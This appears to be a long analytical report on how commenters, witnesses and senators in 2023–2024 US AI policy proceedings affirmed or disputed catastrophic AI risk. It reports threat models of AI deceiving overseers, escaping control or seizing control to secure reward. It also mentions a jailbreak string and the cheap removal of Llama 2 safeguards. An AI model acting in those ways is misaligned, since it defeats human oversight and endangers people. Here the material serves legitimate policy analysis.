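| ADP, a payroll company | "prescriptive regulation may slow innovation", and existing law already applies to AI | Cost, jurisdiction |
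| Johnson & Johnson, a healthcare company | "Industry should be encouraged to self regulate" | Jurisdiction |
| Center for Data Innovation, a think tank | Oversee the operators who deploy algorithms, not the developers, because operators decide more about their effects | None |

None of these passages affirms or disputes the catastrophic risk. Goodman cites the first four organisations for the measures they proposed, and an organisation can propose testing for dangerous capabilities without claiming that millions could die. This applies even to the Center for AI Safety, which released the extinction statement while the docket was open. Counting such a proposal as an affirmation would mean guessing from the organisation's reputation.

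ADP wrote that AI is already subject to existing regulation, "including but not limited to laws against bias and discrimination". This is an argument that new rules are premature, and it doesn't dispute the fourth premise of the argument for catastrophic risk, that safeguards are weak. Those laws wouldn't stop someone from using a model to make a weapon, and ADP doesn't claim in the passage that any other law would. A person could therefore make ADP's argument while believing that AI might eventually be catastrophic. Johnson & Johnson similarly wanted a system that rewards companies for finding and fixing errors and bias, without punishing them for what they find.

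The Center for Data Innovation had a more basic disagreement with the safety groups, about where the danger comes from. It argued that if a model's effects depend mostly on how a bank or hospital uses it, regulators should watch the bank or hospital. The Alignment Research Center thought that testing a model only under the terms of its intended deployment was not enough, because the model might be capable of dangerous behaviour outside them. On that view, regulators who watched only the operators would miss dangers that the developer was better placed to find. If accepted, the Center for Data Innovation's argument would defeat the case for most of the rules that people worried about catastrophe were requesting, though it does not address how likely catastrophe is. The argument also fits none of the nine categories, because the jurisdiction code covers which body should regulate, and this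 argument is about whom to regulate.

### How NTIA used the comments

NTIA published its report in March 2024 with eight recommendations, which it says it drew from the comments, meetings with interested parties and public discussions. Goodman, the principal author, organises one chapter around areas where commenters substantially agreed. She calls these "significant plurality (if not majority) sentiments" and mostly supports them with examples in footnotes, though she reports that more than 90 percent of organisations noted the importance of privacy and data protection.

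The report mentions the subjects closest to catastrophic risk only in a long list of potential harms that commenters had raised. Goodman lists "obstacles to reliable control by humans" and dangerous abilities "falling into the hands of bad actors" alongside inaccurate outputs, discrimination, job losses and damage to the environment, and she doesn't rank the harms by severity.

Those concerns still had some influence on the policy discussion. Goodman writes that commenters suggested extra scrutiny for highly capable models, possibly including certification before release, citing the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. NTIA concluded that obligations should increase with a system's risks and capabilities. It recommended that agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed, which went further than the business groups that thought voluntary commitments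 would be enough. Alan Davidson, who led NTIA, told reporters that government should require independent audits of the highest-risk systems, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024).

In the report, high risk covers systems that could harm people's rights or safety, not only those that could cause a catastrophe, and Davidson said it would look different in each sector, as Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024) reported. A hiring tool that discriminates could qualify. NTIA could recommend audits for such a tool without deciding whether AI might kill millions of people, and a company could oppose those audits without disputing that AI might do so.

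The number of people who raised a concern did not determine how much attention Goodman's NTIA report gave it. Copyright was the most common complaint among individuals, but the report largely omits intellectual property because the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office were already studying it. The report did include a recommendation on liability, which Senator Richard Durbin had requested in a short letter on behalf of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He argued that any accountability regime must include potential state and federal civil liability where AI causes harm. By the time the report appeared, a subcommittee of that committee had been questioning AI executives and researchers in person for months.

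## The Senate's Oversight of AI hearings, 2023–2024

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and September 2024. Its Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, both wanted Congress to pass binding rules. At the second hearing, all three witnesses said that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Their agreement could reflect opinion about AI or only the choice of witnesses, and judging which requires knowing who else testified and what senators asked them.

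| Hearing | Date | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules for Artificial Intelligence | 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University, emeritus) |
| 2. Principles for Regulation | 25 July 2023 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) |
| 3. Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | 12 September 2023 | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
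| 4. The Future of Journalism | Between hearings 3 and 5 | Danielle Coffey (News Media Alliance), Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York), Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters), Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) |
| 5. Election Deepfakes | Between hearings 4 and 6 | David Scanlan (New Hampshire secretary of state), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (Deep Media) |
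| 6. Insiders' Perspectives | 17 September 2024 | Helen Toner (Georgetown University), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (California Initiative for Technology and Democracy) |

The fourth and fifth hearings had narrow subjects. Extinction would have been off topic for a broadcaster testifying about journalism, so silence about it from that panel would mean very little.

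### Leach's thematic analysis

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the whole series, which produced 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She wanted to know which ideas about AI the participants shared and how the technology industry had shaped those ideas. She first classified each witness by the interest they represented. Then she marked passages of one to six lines, most about three, and grouped them into broad themes.

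She found three shared understandings:

- **AI has tremendous potential benefits.** Altman spoke of one day helping to cure cancer, and Russell estimated the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Senators repeated such claims, often without the witnesses' qualifications.
- **AI is inevitable.** Dally said the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause in development was going to happen.
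- **AI nationalism.** On this view, American companies are building technology that carries American values, and heavy regulation would betray those values or help China. Gupta warned senators against adopting China's "state-driven approach".

Leach thinks these ideas replaced evidence and drew attention away from existing harms, such as discrimination and environmental damage. The second and third ideas resemble arguments that opponents of regulation make elsewhere, but neither denies that AI is dangerous. If the genie is out of the bottle, for example, a rule may be futile, but AI may still kill people.

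She writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but her numbers are inconsistent. She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants in her text, while her appendix lists all 21 participants. The appendix places eight people in the technology industry alone. Marcus and Bengio, whom she places in both academia and industry, bring the total to ten, or 48 percent. Mitchell, Saunders and Toner, who have past or partial ties to the industry, bring it to 13, or 62 percent. Bengio is an unusual industry representative because he asked the Senate to require licences and to keep defensive research out of profit-making companies.

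The appendix also shows that no witness represented Meta, a venture capital firm, a labour union or a think tank devoted to limiting government.

The study has no category for catastrophic risk. Leach quotes Altman's fear that his industry could cause "significant harm to the world", but she uses it to show that he took AI's development for granted. She was looking for dominant ideas, so her results could easily omit a lone dissenter. She also coded the testimony alone, gives no frequencies and reports no check by a second reader.

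Some of Leach's examples are open to question. To illustrate AI nationalism, she quotes Senator Amy Klobuchar on an "American way of putting things in place", just before Gupta's case for a hands-off approach. But Klobuchar used that phrase while asking for guardrails, according to the transcript of the July hearing (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. Neither wanted a pause, but both supported licences for powerful systems, and Altman agreed that an agency should be able to take a licence away.

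Her point that qualifications get lost is better supported, and it applies to claims about dangers as well as benefits. Blumenthal told the witnesses at the July hearing that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio answered that it could be a few years or a couple of decades.

### The first hearing

In May, Blumenthal read out a statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, said that jobs were his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

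Altman talked about jobs. Marcus said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear and that the subcommittee ought to find out what was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, which "could happen a lot of different ways", but he didn't name any. This answer is too vague to count as an affirmation. Altman would have made one if he had repeated the statement Blumenthal had read out and called for action.

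Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that Congress might damage AI by regulating it without understanding it, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use AI "to kill all of us". He then asked each witness to propose two or three rules.

- Montgomery wanted companies to disclose their training data and how their models perform, and she wanted Congress to define the highest-risk uses.
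- Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, an agency able to recall products, and money for safety research.
- Altman wanted an agency to license the most capable systems, independent audits, and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

Kennedy had asked the witnesses to accept the assumption, and none of them challenged it, so their answers don't show whether they believed it. Altman came closest to affirming the risk, because he designed his tests around Kennedy's scenario.

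Montgomery was the witness most opposed to a new regulator. She told Senator Lindsey Graham that she didn't think Congress should create an agency for the technology, though she accepted that some tools might need a licence. Her jurisdiction argument was that existing regulators had said they could act in their own fields, and that the government should not slow down its response to present risks. Senator Chris Coons objected that these regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes rules based on use hard to apply.

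Montgomery also called AI "just a tool" to explain why rules should depend on what people do with it. Someone could use the phrase to deny that AI might pursue aims of its own, the third premise of the argument for catastrophic risk, but she gave no reason to think a dangerous system impossible. Altman called GPT-4 a tool too, and he wanted licences because of what later systems might do.

Marcus supported regulation even though he doubted that AI would advance quickly. When discussing when AI would replace workers, he told Blumenthal that it was not close to matching human intelligence "despite all of the media hype", and he suggested it might take 50 years. He cited the unreliability of existing systems and their weakness at planning and reasoning. If mass harm required human-level AI, an opponent of regulation could have used this against the first premise, that dangerous systems are coming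 soon enough to matter now. But Marcus thought existing systems already threatened democracy, and he wanted a cabinet-level organisation to deal with AI.

### The second hearing

Blumenthal spoke of "potentially even human extinction" in July before any witness spoke, and he added that the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced the public's fears. The three witnesses then made their case in prepared opening statements.

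Amodei concentrated on biological weapons. He said the public is safer because some steps in making them require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months studying the problem with biosecurity experts and found that existing AI could supply some of the missing steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He expected AI systems to supply all of them within two to three years if progress continued, which would allow many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. He said private action would not be enough to address this risk.

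Amodei's statement covers the first four premises. It is especially clear on the second, added danger, because he compared AI with a search engine and a textbook. No senator asked for the study's data or questioned whether the trend would continue. Amodei later told Blumenthal that the risks from open-source models released so far were "relatively limited".

Bengio was more concerned about losing control of AI that surpasses human abilities. He said he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. He said it could do severe harm if malicious people directed it or if it developed strategies at odds with human values, and that existing methods were "not demonstrably safe". His argument addresses the first, third and fourth premises.

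For Russell, the problem was how people could "maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves". His main argument, which supports the third premise, was that a system may pursue an objective its developers chose badly and do so too literally, just as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. He said developers of large language models don't even know what the models' objectives are. He thought these models were one part of what human-level AI would require, not human-level AI itself.

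Russell also answered two common objections to regulation. He denied that there was any real tradeoff between safety and innovation, because AI that harms people "is simply not good AI". On competition with China, he thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat at the time. He had visited Chinese AI institutions the month before and said they had mostly been building copies of American systems.

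Most of the questions were about other things. Blumenthal began with the 2024 election. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, chip factories in Taiwan and the pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for ChatGPT. Klobuchar asked about deepfakes and scams, and Senator Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' income. Hawley called control of AI by a few corporations "the true nightmare", ranking it above other dangers, but he gave no reason to doubt that AI could kill people.

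Blumenthal was the only senator who asked about superhuman AI. He assumed the danger was real and asked whether countermeasures were within reach. Bengio replied that good regulation might make a rogue AI 100 times less likely, though he didn't explain the calculation. Russell suggested designing computers to run only programs they could prove safe.

### The later hearings

Dally and Smith represented two of the largest companies in the series, and the third hearing would have been a natural place for them to dispute the risk. Tiber Creek Group's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a firm's summary of that hearing, lists the subjects as oversight, authentication of content, children's safety, national security, jobs, competition and intellectual property. Remarks about uncontrollable AI could fit under oversight or national security, so someone may have made them even though the list does not mention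 them.

Leach quotes Dally telling senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". This is probably a competitiveness argument, although her excerpt doesn't identify the measure he was discussing. She doesn't say whether he, Smith or Hartzog accepted or denied the catastrophic risk, and her categories would not have captured a denial. Her account is therefore not evidence that the risk went undisputed in September, as it had in July.

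The sixth hearing featured witnesses with inside knowledge of AI companies. In a press release reposted by PublicNow (2024), Blumenthal and Hawley said it would explore ways to protect consumers and draw on the witnesses' "firsthand experience in the industry". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) page, the four witnesses included Mitchell, who had worked at Google, and Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI. Leach quotes none of the four, and their careers are not evidence that they feared catastrophe.

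### The testimony side by side

The table codes only the passages described above, so it cannot record silence.

| Witness | Premises addressed | Had a senator asked? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Capability, added danger, route to harm, weak safeguards | No, though Blumenthal had raised extinction | Affirmation |
| Bengio | Capability, route to harm, weak safeguards | Not at first; Blumenthal asked later | Affirmation |
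| Russell | Capability, route to harm | Not at first; Blumenthal asked later | Affirmation |
| Altman | Route to harm, through his proposed tests | Yes, Blumenthal and Kennedy | Raised the subject without a clear position |
| Marcus | None directly; his 50-year estimate concerned jobs | Yes, Kennedy | None |
| Montgomery | None | Yes, Kennedy | Jurisdiction |
| Dally | None in the passages Leach quotes | Leach does not say | Probably competitiveness |

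### Whether the witness list explains the result

The witnesses at the July 2023 hearing were Bengio, Russell and Amodei. Leach notes that Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter that year calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei ran a company whose stated purpose was to make AI safer. Blumenthal had read all three written statements before he opened the hearing, so he knew their arguments in advance. The senators criticised Meta for releasing its LLaMA models, and no one from Meta was there to reply.

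The first two hearings also included very few opponents of regulation. Senator Richard Durbin said in May that he couldn't recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Of the six witnesses, only Montgomery spoke against a new agency, and even she wanted new rules. Any rate of direct dispute among opponents would therefore be based on a single witness.

Still, her testimony suggests that the invitations don't explain everything. When Kennedy raised mass death and when Graham pressed her on why IBM didn't want an agency, she argued both times from existing law and the uses of AI. Those arguments were enough to support IBM's position without denying the risk of catastrophe, and a denial might have lost her some goodwill with worried senators.

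People who were not invited to testify could also make their case. The May record includes submissions from eight outside parties, among them the AI developer Stability AI and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Paul Lekas of SIIA, a software trade association, responded to that hearing with a public statement. He worried that "hype around generative AI will distract from critical issues" and urged Congress to take a "pro-innovation" approach as China and the European Union moved ahead. He did not say what the hype was about. Although one statement can't represent the industry, Lekas was free to choose his subject and did not dispute catastrophic risk either.

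A better test would be for senators to ask opponents of regulation whether the danger was real. In December 2023 the Senate held a forum with "doomsday scenarios" as a stated subject, which made that question much harder to avoid.

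## The Senate's 2023 forum on doomsday scenarios

Seventeen people met a group of senators on 6 December 2023 to discuss "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Some of them thought AI could end human life, while others thought that fear was doing more harm than AI itself. Nearly all filed written statements. In theirs, two participants opposed rules on AI models and explained why they doubted the danger.

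### How the forum differed from a hearing

The meeting was the eighth of nine AI Insight Forums that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hosted in autumn 2023 with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023) reports that Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were not sufficient for AI. The four senators, calling themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later published a policy roadmap that names all 17 participants. It gives the forum a milder title, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", and links to 16 statements, one from each participant except Amanda Ballantyne of the labour federation AFL-CIO. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists all 16 authors except Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University.

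Unlike a hearing, this session took place behind closed doors, as The Hill reported, and the senators moderated. They wanted experts to candidly "challenge each other's perspectives." Participants had to submit statements of up to five pages beforehand, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), so the statements are not replies to one another. Comparing them shows where the arguments conflict, but not who answered whom in the room.

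In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) set aside the forum's first hour for long-term risks and the second for solutions. He asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen or could surpass the smartest humans, and which guardrails, "if any", Congress should adopt. He also hoped the group would spend its time on policies to avert the danger. This framing put the subject clearly on topic, but it meant that anyone who thought the danger wasn't real had to argue against the purpose of the meeting.

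### The case that AI could be catastrophic

Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, made the most alarming argument. He ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He noted that once researchers automate a task such as chess, machines usually overtake people quickly and permanently, and he expected the same for science, persuasion and the pursuit of power. Developers "grow" AI systems more than they design them, so they don't know why a system does what it does. An AI could destroy people without hating them, just as humans have wiped out many other species by pursuing goals that conflicted with theirs.

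Bourgon concluded that if developers build smarter-than-human AI before they solve alignment, the problem of making AI want what people want, the most likely outcome is human extinction. He supported the claim that alignment is unsolved better than the claim that extinction would probably follow. His argument for the second claim relied on a general pattern, that more intelligent things tend to control less intelligent ones, and he did not estimate how often the pattern would hold for machines that people built and trained.

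Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had both testified to the Senate in July. In December, Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, gave three ways an AI could acquire harmful goals:

- **Instruction.** Someone could deliberately order a powerful system to put its own survival first. Bengio noted that some researchers openly want AI to replace humanity.
- **Failed safeguards.** Nobody knows how to install good goals reliably. Researchers had found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question, including how to build weapons.
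- **Reward.** Training rewards some behaviour and penalises the rest, but developers can't verify which goals result. A capable system might come to value the reward itself and take control from its operators to secure it.

He also described a slower route that involved no rebellion. Organisations might hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors were doing so, until people could no longer check it.

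Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, explained how software could act on the world without a body. It can already send email, hire people and buy services, including DNA synthesis. He found it hard to evaluate claims that human-level AI was imminent, but thought it far better to prepare too early than too late.

Two companies that were building such systems also took the risk seriously. Kaplan (2023), writing for Anthropic, which he co-founded, reported in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* that the computation used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, that larger models were predictably more capable, and that training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope. This trend supports the first premise, about capability. Kaplan was much less sure about the other premises and said that making AI safe might turn out to be easy. Anthropic's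 policy at the time required it to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up.

Aleksander Mądry led a team at OpenAI that was preparing to test models for persuasion, cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and the ability to act autonomously. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), he called it "imperative" to take catastrophic risk extremely seriously. He made no argument about how likely a catastrophe was and wanted the discussion to move from hypothetical scenarios to measurement.

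### Andrew Ng's estimate of one in ten million

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who ran the investment firm AI Fund, wrote in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that he saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction. He then broke one scenario into steps, estimated the chance of each over the next 100 years, and multiplied those chances to get an overall probability.

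| Step | Ng's estimate | Premise he denies |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Below 1 in 1,000 | Route to harm |
| Other leading AI systems fail to notice it and stop it | Below 1 in 100 | Weak safeguards |
| The rogue system gains the ability to kill every human | Below 1 in 100 | Capability, severity |

The product of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.01 is one in ten million. Ng called the calculation a hypothetical illustration with debatable assumptions, but he believed the true risk was "vanishingly small".

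His reason for the first figure was that advanced systems already knew that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. Bengio's answer concerns the difference between knowing a rule and having it as a goal. If developers can't verify which goals training produces, good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave. A figure below one in 1,000 is therefore hard to defend, even if a rogue system is unlikely.

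On the second step, Bengio partly agreed with Ng. He wanted several democracies to fund nonprofit laboratories so that if one AI went rogue, others could help defend against it. Ng expected such defences to arise as companies and universities got better at spotting risks. Bengio thought governments would have to build them, and that researchers would first need to solve alignment because the defending AIs might otherwise be unreliable too.

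Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If companies train their systems in similar ways, a flaw that turned one system rogue could also be present in the others, and the chance that none of the others intervened would be much higher than 1 percent. With invented figures of 10 percent, 50 percent and 10 percent, the result is 0.5 percent, which is 50,000 times Ng's. His method makes it clear what people disagree about, but the result depends almost entirely on the numbers they choose.

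For the third step, Ng argued that killing every human would probably require making the Earth uninhabitable, and that safeguards around nuclear weapons would make this very hard. Russell's examples of hiring people and ordering DNA synthesis show how an AI could get around not having direct access to weapons, but he didn't show that these methods could kill everyone. Ng's point about severity is therefore fairly strong against claims of extinction, but weaker against claims of smaller catastrophes. A system that killed a hundred million people would not meet Ng's third step, and Bengio's gradual handover of power would not begin with Ng's first step.

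Ng also converted his result into a rate of one extinction per billion years. The conversion would be reasonable for a hazard that stays the same from century to century, such as an asteroid strike, but AI had changed enormously in the four years before he wrote.

### Who has to prove what

Ng complained that most arguments that AI could cause human extinction amount to "it could happen". He wrote that he couldn't prove AI won't kill everyone, just as he couldn't prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead aliens to wipe us out. He cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how people tend to overestimate the chance of vivid disasters. He also said that fear of AI benefits large companies that want licensing rules to keep out competitors, nonprofits that need donations, and individuals who earn speaking fees. These motives are a reason to check the claims carefully, but they don't show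 that the claims are false, and investors in AI have motives too.

Bengio and Russell wanted developers to demonstrate that a powerful system was safe before releasing it, and both compared this to how governments regulate medicines. Bengio conceded that confidence is limited when nobody has reproduced a danger in a laboratory, but he thought that uncertainty about such large consequences was a reason to act.

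Ng instead wanted the government to fund agencies to work out realistic scenarios and estimate the chance of each. He supported rules for applications such as medical devices and self-driving cars, with stricter duties for companies that reach more users, and he wanted to force large platforms to reveal more about their effects. But he objected to regulating the underlying models. He compared this to regulating electric motors by horsepower, even though both large and small motors could go into dangerous machines.

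### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

The argument over misuse was more concrete. Ng wrote that ChatGPT can tell you how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one remains very hard. Similarly, a would-be terrorist with good advice would still have to do difficult laboratory work and then spread the result. Most of the biologists he had asked seemed to think that making a biological weapon was hard even with AI. Ng was therefore denying the second premise, that AI adds danger.

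Russell cited a study with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which showed how easily chatbots gave detailed advice on creating new pathogens despite their safeguards. The study shows that the advice was available, but it doesn't answer Ng's point about laboratory work. Russell's other example is more damaging to Ng's argument. Ng expected well-funded drug companies to be producing many cures cheaply before AI let terrorists make dangerous organisms, which would give an early warning. But researchers had found it trivial to repurpose a drug-discovery system to propose thousands of highly toxic compounds. Proposing a compound is much easier than making it, but the finding suggests that people may be able to design harmful substances with AI before cures become abundant.

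Titus (2023), who studied AI in the life sciences at the University of Southern California, said in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus* that he had spoken to numerous teams testing whether chatbots could help with biological weapons. All the results he had seen indicated that the models could gather useful information. Each time, he asked how much of it was already on the internet, but to his knowledge nobody had made that comparison. He asked for it to be made, which could help settle the question. He also suggested testing whether AI-designed genetic sequences get past the screening at DNA synthesis companies more easily than expert-designed ones.

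Titus's argument is about marginal risk and doesn't deny the danger. He warned against both overreacting and underreacting, and he described a neglected doomsday scenario in which fear restricts biotechnology and people die for lack of new treatments. None of the statements affirming the danger included the baseline he wanted.

On cyberattacks, Ng argued that AI that finds software flaws favours defenders, who can then fix them. He accepted that a hostile state with advanced AI might overwhelm a regional bank that lacked it, and he wanted more investment in defence. Russell described a demonstration in which a language model wrote a convincing letter to a fictional Harvard student, with a link to a fake login page that captured passwords. Fixing software flaws would not stop such an attack, because it works by deceiving a person. Neither man showed whether attackers or defenders would benefit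 more overall.

### Martin Casado on open source

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opened *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) by criticizing "AI doomerism", which he said people promote with "minimal or no data". He warned that it could lead to misguided regulation and draw attention away from cybersecurity and consumer data. On its own, the opening paragraph is a bare dismissal, because the only reason it gives to think AI won't become dangerous is that others haven't proved it will.

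His direct dispute came later, in a defence of open-source AI. He argued that thousands or millions of people inspect open code and fix its flaws, so heavy regulation is unnecessary. On the worry that nobody can explain how AI models reach their conclusions, he wrote that recent advances "have now solved this problem". If true, this would seriously weaken the fourth premise, because outsiders could examine a model for dangerous tendencies before anyone relied on it.

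Casado didn't name any advance, and Kaplan contradicted him the same day. Kaplan's company was trying to translate the inner workings of neural networks into steps people could understand, which he called "a very difficult problem." He hoped this work might eventually allow something like a code review. Bourgon explained that open inspection helps less with AI than with ordinary software because someone who looks inside a model sees trillions of numbers, which can't be read line by line for mistakes.

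Bengio added that open release makes safeguards easier to remove. Researchers had stripped the protections from Llama 2, which Meta had released openly, with little effort and a few hundred dollars. Once a model is on countless machines, no government can find every copy. But he also feared the concentration of power if one closed system outclassed all others, a concern close to Casado's about large companies. He wanted a regulator to decide which powerful models could be open.

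The rest of Casado's case was that excessive rules would favour large companies over startups, hold back academic research and give China the lead. These arguments about the burden of regulation and competitiveness take up most of his statement.

### Two borderline statements

Janet Haven directed Data & Society, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of technology. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she argued that hypothetical AI threats are "by definition, unprovable and unfalsifiable" and that no empirical evidence justified making them the main focus of policy. She pointed out that politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war had clear evidence of what nuclear weapons do. Haven wanted Congress to deal first with harms such as false arrests and biased medical decisions.

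Haven's reasons are about priorities. She calls a possible doomsday "a risk" that lawmakers should take into account, so hers is an other-harms argument, though another coder might treat the missing evidence as a denial of the first or third premise. Her claim that the threats are unfalsifiable conflicts with her own example of researchers who tested whether AI could help create new poisons and weapons. She says this research helped show how a model might pose an existential threat. Haven also supports regulation. She asks for mandatory testing and the option to refuse unsafe systems, and she thinks rules for present harms would help with future ones.

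In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (2023), Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared fears of "God-like AI" to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She noted that this did not happen and that halting the research would have been misguided. But she wrote that policymakers still need to "contend with the potential risks" of AI because experts disagree and policymakers can't know who is right. She proposed an institute that would watch for human-level AI much as astronomers search for signs of alien life.

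The affirming statements contain a good answer to her comparison. Physicists did not set out to make a dangerous black hole, whereas companies were trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people. Bengio also wrote that researchers understand AI systems far less well than engineers in almost any other field understand what they build.

### The statements coded

The table covers ten of the 16 published statements. It leaves out those of Vijay Balasubramaniyan, Okezue Bell, Rocco Casagrande, Huey-Meei Chang, Renée Cummings and Robert Playter.

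| Author | Position on the premises | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | Denies all five across his different scenarios | Direct dispute, other-harms, cost |
| Casado | Denies weak safeguards | Direct dispute, bare dismissal, other-harms, cost, competitiveness |
| Titus | Wants evidence on added danger | Marginal-risk, cost |
| Haven | Accepts the possibility and questions its priority | Other-harms |
| Omaar | Criticises the fear but accepts a need to prepare | Raised the subject without a clear position |
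| Bengio | Supports all five | Affirmation |
| Russell | Supports all five | Affirmation |
| Bourgon | Supports capability, route to harm, weak safeguards and severity | Affirmation |
| Kaplan | Supports capability firmly and route to harm tentatively | Affirmation |
| Mądry | Treats misuse and autonomous AI as routes to harm | Affirmation |

Five of the ten affirm the risk, two directly dispute it and none is silent. A stricter coder might not count Mądry among the five, because he never says what a catastrophe would involve. Anywhere from two to eight of all 16 could directly dispute the risk, so these figures can't be read as shares of the whole forum.

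Only Ng and Casado objected to licensing AI models, and both gave reasons to doubt the danger. They show that an opponent of regulation could make that argument to senators, though two invited participants can't represent opponents generally. Ng's version is detailed enough to check step by step.

Some claims on both sides apply only to the systems and tests of 2023. Ng relied partly on how well those systems avoided accidental harm, and Titus described the tests that existed then. Bourgon wrote that present-day AI posed no existential threat, and Kaplan wrote that it posed no "imminent concern", but both expected more dangerous systems later, so quoting either of them to show that a newer model is safe would misrepresent their argument.

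Schumer told reporters that the panellists had taken a calmer approach than many AI experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) thought everyone could agree that unchecked AI poses "both immediate and long-term risks", a claim broad enough for both Ng and Bourgon to accept. The senators' roadmap encouraged committees to assess how likely human-level AI was and how large its risks would be, and to investigate the differences between closed and open-source models, without siding with either Ng or Bourgon. NTIA had by then asked for public comment on open models.

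## The 2024 inquiry into open-weight models

NTIA opened its second AI docket in February 2024 and asked the public which risks were the most severe, a question it had left out of the first. The policy choice was narrower than in 2023, namely whether developers should stay free to publish the weights of their most capable models for anyone to download. Many organisations advised officials to count only the danger that openness adds beyond what people can already do. This marginal-risk argument comes closer to disputing catastrophic risk than a complaint about cost does, but a person who is very afraid of AI can also make it.

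### Why NTIA asked and what its questions assumed

The executive order of October 2023, which had required the consultation, concerned what it called "dual-use foundation models". A model belongs to this class only if it performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It must also have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across many contexts. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the inquiry, includes the order's three examples of what such a model might do:

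- make it much easier for non-experts to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- find and exploit software flaws automatically in powerful cyberattacks
- evade human control through deception or obfuscation

NTIA quoted the definition in its Federal Register notice but ended the quotation just before these examples. It asked 52 questions, counting sub-parts, and did not mention biological weapons or AI that escapes human control in any of them. It did mention threats to infrastructure, public health, democracy and defence. Commenters who feared catastrophe could raise it under the most severe risks, but they would have had to do so unprompted.

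Under the definition, a model had to be dangerous to belong to the class, so anyone who thought that no language model could do serious harm would have had to tell NTIA that the class was empty. NTIA also assumed that openness has benefits, since it asked what they were in a question with five further parts. It was less sure that a release could be undone, and asked whether anyone could regain control of weights that had already spread, how reliably, and at what cost.

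NTIA asked how the security risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and of "other types of software systems and information resources". This question matters most for reading the replies because it is the marginal-risk argument in question form. A company that made the argument was answering NTIA's question, so making it is little evidence of whether the company was avoiding a harder subject.

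### Who answered

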